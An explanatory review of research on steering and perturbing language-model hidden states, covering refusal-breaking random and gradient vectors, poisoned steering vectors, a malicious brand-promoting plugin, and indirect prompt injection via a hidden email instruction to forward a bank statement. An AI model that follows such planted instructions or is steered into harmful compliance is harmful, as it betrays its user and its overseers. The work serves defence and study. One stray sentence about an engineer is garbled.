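# Activation-level attacks and defences for language models, and what they show about prompt injection

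## Hidden states, steering and prompt injection

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), computes long lists of numbers for each one, called hidden states or activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Most people who use a model can affect its hidden states only by changing the text they send. Anyone with access to the running model can also change them directly, by adding other numbers to them. Activation-level attacks do this to make a model misbehave, and activation-level defences do it to prevent misbehaviour.

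Prompt injection is an attack through text. In its most troublesome form, an attacker plants an instruction in material that a model later retrieves, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows the instruction. Researchers disagree about how closely this is related to tampering with hidden states. It is unclear whether a model that withstands altered activations will also withstand hostile text, or vice versa.

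### One email through a transformer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread email. The mailbox holds one new message: "The budget meeting has moved to Thursday." The assistant calls a mail tool, and the application appends the returned text, called the tool result, to the user's request. The assistant runs on a transformer, the standard design for language models. To keep the sizes realistic, this example uses those of gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 24 layers and hidden states of 2,880 numbers each.

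The software first cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector of 2,880 numbers for each, its embedding. At this stage the vector for "Thursday" is the same in every email that contains the word. The layers then revise it. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens earlier in the text, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector on its own. Both steps add to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

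h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feed-forward)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that an outsider adds at layer 12 is therefore still present in the input to layer 13, and the later layers handle it like anything else in the sum.

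By the upper layers the state at "Thursday" can hold much more than the name of a weekday, for instance that this is the new date of a meeting. Now suppose the assistant has written "The budget meeting is now on". The model takes the hidden state of the last token, "on", after the final layer L, rescales it (the step written LN below) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary:

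p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the 201,088 results add up to 1. "Thursday" should get a high probability, because attention has carried information from the email forward to the word "on". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The model computes 24 hidden states of 2,880 numbers for each token, or 69,120 numbers per token, and somebody with the right access can overwrite any of them.

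### Adding a vector, adding noise

Steering means adding a fixed vector to hidden states in order to change behaviour in a chosen way:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state the model computed, v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h, and α is the dose. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as adding the vector at every token position, though an operator can also steer only some tokens.

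Activation noise has no intended direction:

h' = h + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε adds a separate random number to each of the d entries of h, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its length is typically about σ√d, but it typically moves h only about σ along any one direction chosen in advance. With 2,880 entries, √d is about 54, so noise as long as a steering vector moves the hidden state mostly in other directions and, on average, only about a fiftieth as far along the steering direction.

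A value of σ means little without the model it was used on, because models differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the strongest noise at which each of eight models could still answer easy comprehension questions with at least 95% accuracy. The noise was added to the attention and feed-forward outputs for one sentence of the prompt. The limit was σ = 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, nearly seventy times as much. The dose of a steering vector is likewise meaningful only relative to the model and the vector's length.

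The usual way to get a steering vector is to take a difference in means. Collect one set of examples that shows the behaviour and one that does not, record the hidden states at the same layer and position, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(h over examples with the behaviour) − mean(h over examples without it)

A simplified example uses hidden states with two entries instead of 2,880. In three runs an assistant followed an instruction in an email, and its states were (4, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3). In three other runs it ignored the instruction, and its states were (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). A new email produces the state (3, 2), which is nearer the "followed" mean. Adding the steering vector scaled by α = −0.5 changes the state to (3, 2) − (1.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 1.5), close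 to the "ignored" mean. With α = −1 the state becomes (0, 1), which overshoots that mean. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector moves the state far from any that the model produces in ordinary use, and the model's answers can then degrade for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets. If the followed instructions were all in invoices and the ignored ones all in meeting notes, v would partly encode document type. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) therefore uses paired episodes that differ only in the factor of interest. Even with a clean contrast, a direction can correlate with a behaviour without controlling it, and the only way to find out is to steer with it. Two of the paper's candidate directions separated attacks from harmless content very well, but adding or subtracting them did not change what the model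 did.

### Instructions inside the data

In a jailbreak, the user prompts a model into doing something its developer trained it to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is also the user, who types instructions meant to override the application's, for example to make a customer-service bot reveal its configuration. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by a third party who controls a resource the model takes in. The user is often the victim of these attacks. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) was an early demonstration of them, against Bing's chatbot among other systems.

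The email example becomes an indirect injection if the mailbox also holds a second message, which looks like an invoice but contains an instruction the user cannot see. The instruction is to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The mail tool returns both messages. Attention carries information forward from the hidden instruction just as it did from "Thursday", and the model may then call the tool that sends email. Russinovich's paper includes a real sample of this kind, in which a user asks for a summary and the undefended model sends the attacker's email.

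Criminals are already trying prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research by the security company Barracuda, which described an invoice email with a hidden block instructing the summarising AI to add a fake priority action to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analysed was.

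Forwarding a document is an ordinary request, and the assistant should comply if the user makes it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little against the request in the invoice, because the problem is where it came from.

And the model has no reliable way to tell where a request came from. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of these applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. In gpt-oss, special tokens mark where each message begins and who its author is, and OpenAI trained the model to rank the authors when they conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and, at the bottom, tool. But the markers sit in the same stream as everything else, and the ranking is a habit that the model acquired from examples. Habits fail some of the time. In one of OpenAI's tests a user message tried to extract the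 words "access granted" against the system message's orders. The smaller gpt-oss model held out in 64% of cases, the larger one in 78% and OpenAI's o4-mini in 92%. (This was direct injection, on models from 2025.)

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with its database counterpart in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Attackers used to smuggle commands into databases through web forms, and programmers learned to stop them with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never runs a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, including any label that reads "this is only data". Filters for suspicious phrases don't solve the problem, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. He thinks it quite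 likely that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he advises developers to put hard limits on what the surrounding system can do.

His argument does not rule out one kind of defence. The serving software, unlike the model, can identify exactly which tokens came from a tool, because it inserted them. An operator who can edit hidden states can treat those tokens differently from the user's, whatever the text contains, and some defences do this.

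### Measuring an injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out office, Slack, travel and banking tasks in simulated software while planted instructions appear in the tool results. Fixed code then inspects the mailbox or bank account to check whether the attacker achieved their goal. The first version paired 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

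The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Benign utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks when nobody attacks it, which AgentDojo measures as the share of user tasks solved. The two figures should be read together, because an assistant that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Russinovich therefore rejects any defence that reaches zero by making the model stop acting. Incompetence also lowers the rate. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which they attributed partly to weak models failing at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Rates from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers count an attack as successful only if the attacker's exact words reach their destination, while others count it if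 the model performs the injected action at all.

### Who can reach the hidden states

The sender of the invoice cannot add a vector to the model's hidden states. They can only write an email, a capability NIST calls resource control. The user of a hosted assistant has query access, which is black-box, so they can also only send text.

White-box access means being able to read or change a model's internals. Anyone who runs open weights on their own machine has it, as do a server's operator and any intruder who gains control of the server. Suppliers of components can have it too. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and found that plugins could read and write the residual stream at any layer. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed that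 an attacker can poison the datasets from which users make their vectors.

An attacker can sometimes read a model's hidden states without being able to change them directly in the victim's assistant. If the assistant runs on an open model, the invoice's sender can download the same weights, study the hidden states at home and use them to work out better wording. Russinovich grants his strongest attacker even the exact vector that the defender uses. In both cases, the attacker can still send the victim's assistant only text.

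### Attack, stress test or defence

Changing a model's activations may itself be an attack, and how serious it is depends on who has access. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain its open models to get past their refusals, so a person who steers their own copy gains little they could not get by other means. The threat is more serious when one party controls the activations and another relies on the answers, as when a company installs a plugin from a stranger.

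Activation-level attacks may also serve as a stress test. On this view, if a small change to a model's activations makes it misbehave, its good behaviour is fragile and some text will probably break it too, so the test is useful even if no real attacker could make that change. This inference needs evidence that models that misbehave easily when their activations are altered also misbehave easily in response to text. Mishra and colleagues warn against assuming this, because a steered state may not be prompt-reachable, meaning that no input text would produce it in the unmodified model.

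Editing hidden states may also be a tool for defence, where the defender has the advantage of being able to make such edits while the invoice's sender cannot. A successful defence would lower the attack success rate with little loss of benign utility, even against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence. It could succeed even if the stress test turned out to be worthless, because a vector that pushes the invoice's tokens into states no email could produce might still stop the model from leaking the bank statement.

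## Attacks that add chosen or random vectors to hidden states

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a language model's output an attacker can control by changing a few of its hidden states. His models were small even for 2023, with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and he made them produce strings of random tokens, so the experiments did not test refusal. The paper is still useful because he quantified the attacker's control and compared it with the control available through text.

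### Dictating the output exactly

Fort started with a context of random tokens, looked up their embeddings and added a perturbation P to the vectors of the first a tokens. He also drew a random target string T of t tokens. He then used gradients to adjust P so as to reduce the loss

loss(P) = −(1/t) · Σ log p(T_i | context with P added, T_1, …, T_(i−1))

which falls as each target token becomes more probable after the ones before it. A gradient gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each entry of P, so an attacker can improve thousands of entries at once. An attack succeeded if the model, always taking its most probable next token, produced the target. Nothing limited the size of P.

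Short targets nearly always worked and long ones failed. Fort took t_max to be the length at which the success rate fell to 50%, and found that it grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled:

t_max = κa

The constant κ, which he calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control by changing one token's activations. For Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, it was about 128. When the attacker could change only a fraction f of the entries, the number of controllable output tokens fell to that fraction. Requiring the same P to work in n different contexts, each with its own target, divided the number by n. So changing half of one token's entries, with the same change shared among four contexts, should control 128 × ½ ÷ 4 = 16 tokens in each. In the smallest Pythia model, putting up to 100 random tokens between the perturbation and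 the output had no visible effect, and with 2,000 tokens between them, changing one position still controlled about eight output tokens.

His explanation is a mismatch of dimensions. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an image classifier may sort such pictures into only ten classes. With so many directions to move in and so few classes, almost any picture lies close to regions belonging to all the others, and a small nudge changes the answer. A language model let Fort vary both sides of this comparison. Each extra target token multiplies the number of possible outputs by about 50,000, and each extra attacked token gives the attacker another d numbers to set. If control depends only on this count, then input bits and output bits should stay in proportion:

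d · p = χ · κ · log₂V

Here p is the number of bits that store each entry (16) and V is the vocabulary size. The attack resistance, χ, is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit. In Pythia-70M, d is 512, so one hidden state holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, while picking one token out of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits. A perfectly efficient attacker could therefore dictate about 524 tokens from one hidden state. Fort dictated 24, which gives a χ of 21.7.

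Across five Pythia models, χ stayed between 15 and 25 while κ varied fivefold, which is decent support for the counting explanation. The law is only approximate, though. The largest Pythia model had the widest hidden states but a lower κ than the second largest, and Microsoft's Phi-1 had a χ of 49.

For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M through its text. He replaced the opening tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the token that worked best. Forcing a single output token took about eight input tokens, so controlling the activations at one position was some 200 times as powerful as controlling the token there. Per bit of input, however, text was 2.6 times as efficient, needing about 8.3 input bits per output bit compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary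 vectors.

I would not lean on the exact ratio, was one to ask an engineer; both figures have some slack in them.

 

A better search over tokens might need fewer than 8.3 bits, and a model may not use all 16 bits in each entry. If it used only about six of them, the two kinds of attack would be equally efficient.

The comparison suggests that activation attacks are strong mostly because hidden states give the attacker far more freedom than text does. A model can be easy to control through its hidden states without having a flaw that text could exploit. Fort ran both attacks on only one model, so his results cannot show whether models that resist one attack also resist the other.

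Fort argued that such attacks could happen in practice. Models that accept pictures insert image embeddings among the text embeddings, and some retrieval systems insert encoded documents without turning them into tokens. An attacker who controls that pipeline can write the vectors directly, but one who only supplies the picture or document has to go through the encoder, and so has less freedom to choose the vectors than Fort had.

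### Random directions and refusal

Refusal is a much easier target than an exact string because there are only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The counting argument applies here as it does to an image classifier, with thousands of directions and very few classes. A random vector has practically no chance of making a model print 24 chosen tokens, but it might well turn a refusal into compliance.

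Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. The researchers then chose a random direction and a vector length equal to c times the average length of the hidden states at one layer. They added this same vector at that layer to every token of the request and the answer, except special tokens. Another language model judged the answers and counted gibberish as safe. When people checked 100 answers it had marked harmful, they disagreed with six.

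Random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. An earlier version of the paper reported a range of 2% to 27%. Averaged over all 100 requests and 1,000 random vectors, the rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B at c = 0.75 and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B at c = 0.5. Llama complied with 13% of requests in the fraud category but only 0.1% of those in the sexual content and economic harm categories. At c = 0.75, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than 1%, so the model was still working normally in other respects.

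Korznikov and colleagues tested how the vector's length and the layer affect compliance, using a single request for a bomb-making tutorial. Falcon3-7B complied most often at c = 0.75, in 3% of runs, and less often at higher values because its answers became incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 18% of runs, but only at c = 2, where the added vector is twice as long as the hidden state. It was most vulnerable at layer 16, halfway through the model, and much less so in the late layers. They infer that refusal develops in the early and middle layers, where an added vector can still disrupt it.

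They also steered with vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Under identical settings, these vectors produced 1 to 4 percentage points more compliance than random ones. The most effective had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity" and modal verbs expressing possibility. The company Goodfire offered a public service for steering Llama with such features, and at the service's default settings the "brand identity" feature got the model to write a scam email. A customer adjusting a model's writing style could therefore have weakened its refusals by accident.

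Of 1,000 features, 353 broke at least five of the 100 requests, which is unsurprising given that features broke 4.6% of requests on average. The poor overlap between requests is more informative. A feature that broke a request in one category was often hardly more likely than any other feature to break one in a different category, and the most potent feature broke only 35 requests. An operator therefore can't show that a steering vector is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

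### Why a chosen direction beats a random one

Suppose a flat boundary separates the hidden states that lead to refusal from those that lead to compliance. The current state is on the refusal side, at distance r from the boundary, and n is the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. An attacker who knows n can reach the boundary by adding r·n and cross it by adding a larger multiple of n.

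An attacker who does not know n adds a Gaussian vector of length about L. Its component along n, the only part that brings the state closer to the boundary, has a standard deviation of just L/√d. The state crosses if the component exceeds r. With Z standing for a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability is

P(cross) = P(Z > r√d/L) = Φ(−r√d/L)

where Φ(x) is the chance that Z falls below x. Take d = 4,096, so that √d = 64, and r = 1. A random vector of length 64 crosses with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%, whereas a chosen vector needs a length of only 1.

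| Length of random vector | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.003% |
| 32 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 16% |
| 128 | 31% |

The chance that a random vector crosses the boundary never exceeds 50%, however long the vector is, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. Short random vectors almost never cross it, so defences can add mild noise on purpose.

Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 entries, so the formula also gives a rough estimate of how close its refusals are to failing. A compliance rate of 4.6% at c = 0.75 would put the boundary at a distance of about 2% of the length of a typical hidden state. The rates of 13% and 0.1% for different categories would correspond to distances of about 1.3% and 3.6%. A less than threefold difference in distance would therefore produce a 130-fold difference in compliance, so a model that rarely complies under random steering may still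 be close to the boundary. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has shown that the boundary is flat.

The same model helps to explain the most effective attack in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Korznikov and colleagues took 20 random vectors that had each made a language model comply with the same harmful request, averaged them, and tested the averaged vector on the other 99 requests. Compliance was on average four times as high as under random steering. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon3-7B and reached 50.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, although averaging made the attack weaker for Qwen2.5-32B. The attacker must be able to steer the model and read its answers, but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

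Averaging can turn a tendency too weak to notice in single vectors into a strong attack. In the example with r = 1 and L = 64, the random vectors that cross the boundary have a component of about 1.5 towards it. Averaging 20 of them preserves that component, while the rest of their length points in unrelated directions and mostly cancels, shrinking from 64 to about 14. When the average is scaled back to length 64, it moves the state almost 7 units towards the boundary. Even if the boundary for another request faced a mostly different direction, so that only three-tenths of this movement was towards it, the state would still move 2 units, twice the distance needed to cross.

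An attacker with access to gradients can compute an effective vector instead of searching for one. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random and gradient-chosen vectors of equal length, adding them at one layer as the model generated its answer. They chose vectors by computing how changes to the hidden state would affect the probability of a harmful opening to the answer. They tried every layer in turn on 100 harmful requests. At the most vulnerable layer, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 41% with random vectors and 82% with chosen ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 45% and 74%. On the base version of Llama, which has not had the same safety training, they were 69% and 64%, perhaps because there was little refusal left to overcome.

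Gu and colleagues rescale each perturbation to have the same mean and spread as the hidden state, which makes it as long as the state itself (c = 1 on the scale used in *The Rogue Scalpel*), although they describe it as small. If refusal had a flat boundary 2% of that distance away, a well-chosen vector of this length would succeed every time. A gradient describes the slope at the starting point, so it can be a poor guide to how the model behaves that far away.

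Gu and colleagues' 41% success rate for random vectors is also far higher than the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues found on the same model. The difference may not mean much, because Gu and colleagues report the best layer after trying them all. They also added the vectors at a higher strength and used different requests and a different judge. They report that random vectors break 96% of requests if success at any layer counts, but this gives the attacker one attempt per layer.

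In one experiment, Gu and colleagues combined random vectors with GCG, a text attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and adding random vectors raised that to 93%. Random vectors alone had succeeded on 96%, so the result is weak evidence that the two attacks reinforce each other. Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on perturbed activations, which lowered the attack's success rate.

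### Steering vectors made for other purposes

Most people who steer models are not trying to attack them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. In one of the exceptions, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%.

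The researchers then wrapped the requests in two simple jailbreak templates. One forbids apologies and other phrases typical of refusals, and the other makes the model begin its answer with a set sentence. With these templates, steering often raised the jailbreak success rate by more than 30 percentage points, and by as much as 57. Some vectors lowered it by as much as 50 points. A vector's intended purpose was a poor predictor of its effect. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AIs made the models harder to jailbreak.

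A boundary model can simply explain why templates amplify steering. Suppose that the distances of different requests from the boundary follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. About 2% of requests already lie across the boundary, and a vector that moves every state 0.5 towards it raises this to 7%, a gain of under 5 points. If a template first reduces the mean distance to 0.5, 31% lie across, and the same vector raises this to 50%, a gain of 19 points. The vector is no stronger, but more requests now lie within 0.5 of the boundary. Any two influences that favour compliance could combine like this, so the amplification does not show that text and steering work through the same mechanism.

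Li and colleagues tested whether the steering vectors worked through the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. They measured each vector's cosine similarity to that direction, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the six models, this similarity correlated strongly with the vector's effect, at between −0.92 and −0.95 under the template that dictates the opening sentence. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

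When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on jailbreaks typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Most of the effect should have disappeared if overlap with the refusal direction were the whole cause. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

Korznikov and colleagues had already concluded that alignment with the refusal direction could not explain their results, because their 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with it. That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the boundary at 2% of a state's length and a dose of 0.75, a cosine of about 0.026 would be enough to cross. The individual cosines are better evidence because some of the most effective features had positive values and others negative ones, so they cannot all have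 worked by pushing states the same way along the refusal direction.

Other work from 2026 suggests that different steering vectors weaken safety in partly the same way. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built from harmless data, to make a model more compliant or have it write in JSON, substantially increased jailbreak success. They made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the hidden states of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolates the part of each vector that weakens safety. For three behaviours, these parts had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84 with one another. Subtracting their average from a fourth vector, for sycophancy, cut the rise in attack success on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from about 10 points to about 5 and left the intended effect in place. The severity of the problem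 varies a good deal, and *SteeringSafety* finds that it depends on the combination of steering method, model and type of harm. Anyone who steers a model to defend against prompt injection should therefore check that it still refuses harmful requests.

### Refusal and prompt injection

A safety-trained model can evidently still write the answers it refuses to give, and adding a vector with no harmful content to its hidden states can be enough to make it do so. This is a real weakness for anyone who lets customers or plugins steer a model. It is harder to judge how small a vector would be enough, because the random vectors in these experiments were often about as long as the hidden states they were added to.

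None of these attacks is a prompt injection. In the refusal experiments, the harmful request came from the user, and the attack worked if the model answered it. Li and colleagues call the template that dictates the opening sentence "prefix injection", but it is also a jailbreak. None of the researchers planted an instruction in a tool result and measured whether the model followed it. Models don't learn to refuse tasks like forwarding the bank statement in the email example. A model could therefore refuse all 100 JailbreakBench requests under all of these perturbations and still send the statement to the attacker.

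## Poisoned steering vectors

An attacker can influence an assistant's hidden states without access to its server by putting a steering vector on the internet and getting the assistant's operator to install and use it.

An early version of this idea, from November 2023, appears in *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024). The paper assumes an attacker who has white-box access to an open model but lacks the resources to fine-tune it. The attacker makes a steering vector from the average difference between the model's hidden states and those of a model without safety training, then publishes the altered model on a sharing site or offers it as a web service.

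On a set of harmful requests, this vector cut Llama-2-7B's refusal rate from 76% to 48%, and that of Vicuna-7B, another open model, from 82% to 2%. The text attack GCG did better than the vector on Llama, reducing refusals to 16%, and matched it on Vicuna. The vector was better hidden, however, because the victims' prompts contain nothing suspicious.

Wang and Shu proposed two countermeasures but tested neither. One is to check that a deployed model comes with no additional files. The other is to build models so that adding anything to the residual stream produces meaningless output. Both would also rule out legitimate steering, because an operator who downloads a vector on purpose needs the additional file and needs the model to produce meaningful output when the vector is added.

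### A formatting vector that weakens refusal

People already download steering vectors. Aidakhmetov and colleagues (June 2026) point out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, can apply a downloaded vector with a single option. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models.

The attacker offers a bundle of paired example texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended steering strength and a certificate. A careful user can recompute the vector from the texts, read the texts and try the vector on ordinary requests. The attacker wants the bundle to pass all three checks and still weaken the model's refusals.

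The vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of requests with a formatting instruction, such as to write in lowercase, and the same requests without it. The attacker replaces a few words outside the instruction with closely related ones, such as "poem" with "poetry". Each replacement shifts a text's hidden state slightly, and an automated search keeps the replacements that turn the vector towards weaker refusal. The selected shifts add up in the average, whereas small accidental ones would mostly cancel out.

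This works because features are entangled. A model encodes formatting, topic and harmfulness in the same few thousand numbers, so changing one may also change the others.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, the first for lowercase writing and the second for willingness to comply with harmful requests. The unpoisoned vector is (3, 0). The word changes raise the second entry by an average of 0.75 in the texts with the instruction and lower it by 0.75 in the others, so the vector becomes (3, 1.5). It is only 12% longer, but its cosine similarity to the compliance direction has risen from 0 to 0.45. At a dose of 2, it adds 6 to the lowercase entry and 3 to the compliance entry. A user who asks for a recipe sees only the lowercase text, because there was nothing to refuse, but when someone makes a harmful request, the increase in the second entry makes the model more likely to comply.

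Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. About 120 replacements across 40 texts raised the cosine from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59. The models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests when steered with the poisoned vectors. With unpoisoned vectors at the same dose, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases.

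The poisoned vectors passed most of the user's checks:

- **Recomputing the vector.** This always succeeds, because the vector really does come from the published texts.
- **Trying it on ordinary requests.** The promised formatting appeared about as often as with the honest vector, or more often. The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where even the honest vector worked only 14% of the time, so a user would probably have discarded it.
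- **Reading the texts.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to look for harmful or tampered text, flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those came from a single sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the search had swapped the refrigerator for something unsuitable.

The result is convincing for these two models, but both are small. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that larger models may organise their hidden states differently.

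### Removing the refusal component

A user can defend against this by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1:

v_clean = v − (v · r)r

In the example, this turns (3, 1.5) back into (3, 0). In the experiments, it removed on average 82% of the extra compliance that the poisoning caused, and changed how often the formatting appeared by at most 9 percentage points.

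The defence worked much better on poisoned steering vectors than on honest ones, where Li and colleagues typically got a 15% to 25% reduction from the same operation. This is probably because the attacker's search had concentrated the harm in one direction, whereas honest vectors affect refusal through several. The defence might remove little of the harm if an attacker instead searched for compliance itself, through any direction that produced it.

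Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps the cosine below a limit to escape detection. With a limit of 0.10, compliance in their strongest case fell from 55% to 6%, against 4% for the honest vector. But this attacker still searched along the same single direction, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who look for other directions.

They recommend testing shared vectors on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. This is sound advice if the set of requests is broad, and the test does not require knowing the attacker's method.

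### Corrupted examples and robust averages

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder form of poisoning, replacing whole examples instead of single words. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and 800 training pairs for each of six traits, including power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs.

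Simple arithmetic predicts much of what they found. Let v be the honest vector and ε the fraction of corrupted pairs. The expected result depends on the kind of corruption:

| Corruption | Expected vector |
|---|---|
| Random text in both halves of a pair | (1 − ε)v |
| Swapped labels | (1 − 2ε)v |
| Pairs for another trait, with vector u | (1 − ε)v + εu |

Random text and swapped labels shorten the vector without changing its direction. With 20% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and a higher dose makes up for the loss. Consistent with this, the measured vectors changed a lot in length but very little in direction.

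Pairs for another trait are more dangerous because they add a second effect to the steering vector. If the other trait's vector u is as long as the intended vector v and perpendicular to it, corrupting 30% of the pairs gives a vector with 0.7 of the intended effect and 0.3 of the other. The operator sees the intended trait working and may not notice the other one.

Steering generally remained effective with 10% to 20% of the data corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. Coordinated corruption did the most harm and usually strengthened the injected trait, except in a minority of tests on the two larger models.

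The most effective remedy was to replace the ordinary mean with a robust one. The ordinary mean weights every example equally, so a cluster of bad examples can shift it a long way. The Lee–Valiant estimator uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data, then averages again, giving less weight to examples the further they lie outside that part. It had almost no effect on clean data. With up to 30% random or mislabelled examples, it nearly restored the honest vector's performance.

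The robust estimator was less reliable when the injected trait resembled the intended one. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking examples into wealth-seeking data, it misclassified genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Most other robust estimators did little better than the ordinary mean. Anderson and colleagues suspect that hidden states are not distributed as the estimators assume. Having fewer examples than dimensions probably makes matters worse, though ten times as much data did not solve the problem.

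An attacker does not necessarily have to corrupt a fifth of a dataset. Aidakhmetov and colleagues replaced about 120 words, at most five per text, so they must have changed at least 24 of the 40 texts. A robust average works by identifying a minority of examples far from the rest. It has no obvious way to correct a small shift shared by most examples, and neither paper tested it against this attack.

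Steering vectors can also be flawed without an attacker. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), drawing about 90% of the examples from one group of topics cut the steering score of one standard method by 46%, because the vector pointed mostly toward the topic. A method that filters out variation unrelated to the intended concept retained 88% of its performance. An operator who finds a strange component in a downloaded vector therefore can't assume that someone put it there maliciously.

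### Plugins and sparse autoencoders

Some steering files contain more than a fixed vector. Yan and colleagues built a malicious plugin with a small controller that reads the hidden state and chooses between two vectors. One strengthens refusal, which is the plugin's advertised purpose, and the other promotes a brand. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers to neutral consumer questions that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 27% to 98%, while refusals of unsafe requests rose from 84% to 98%. Testing the plugin only on harmful requests would show the improvement in refusals but not the brand promotion.

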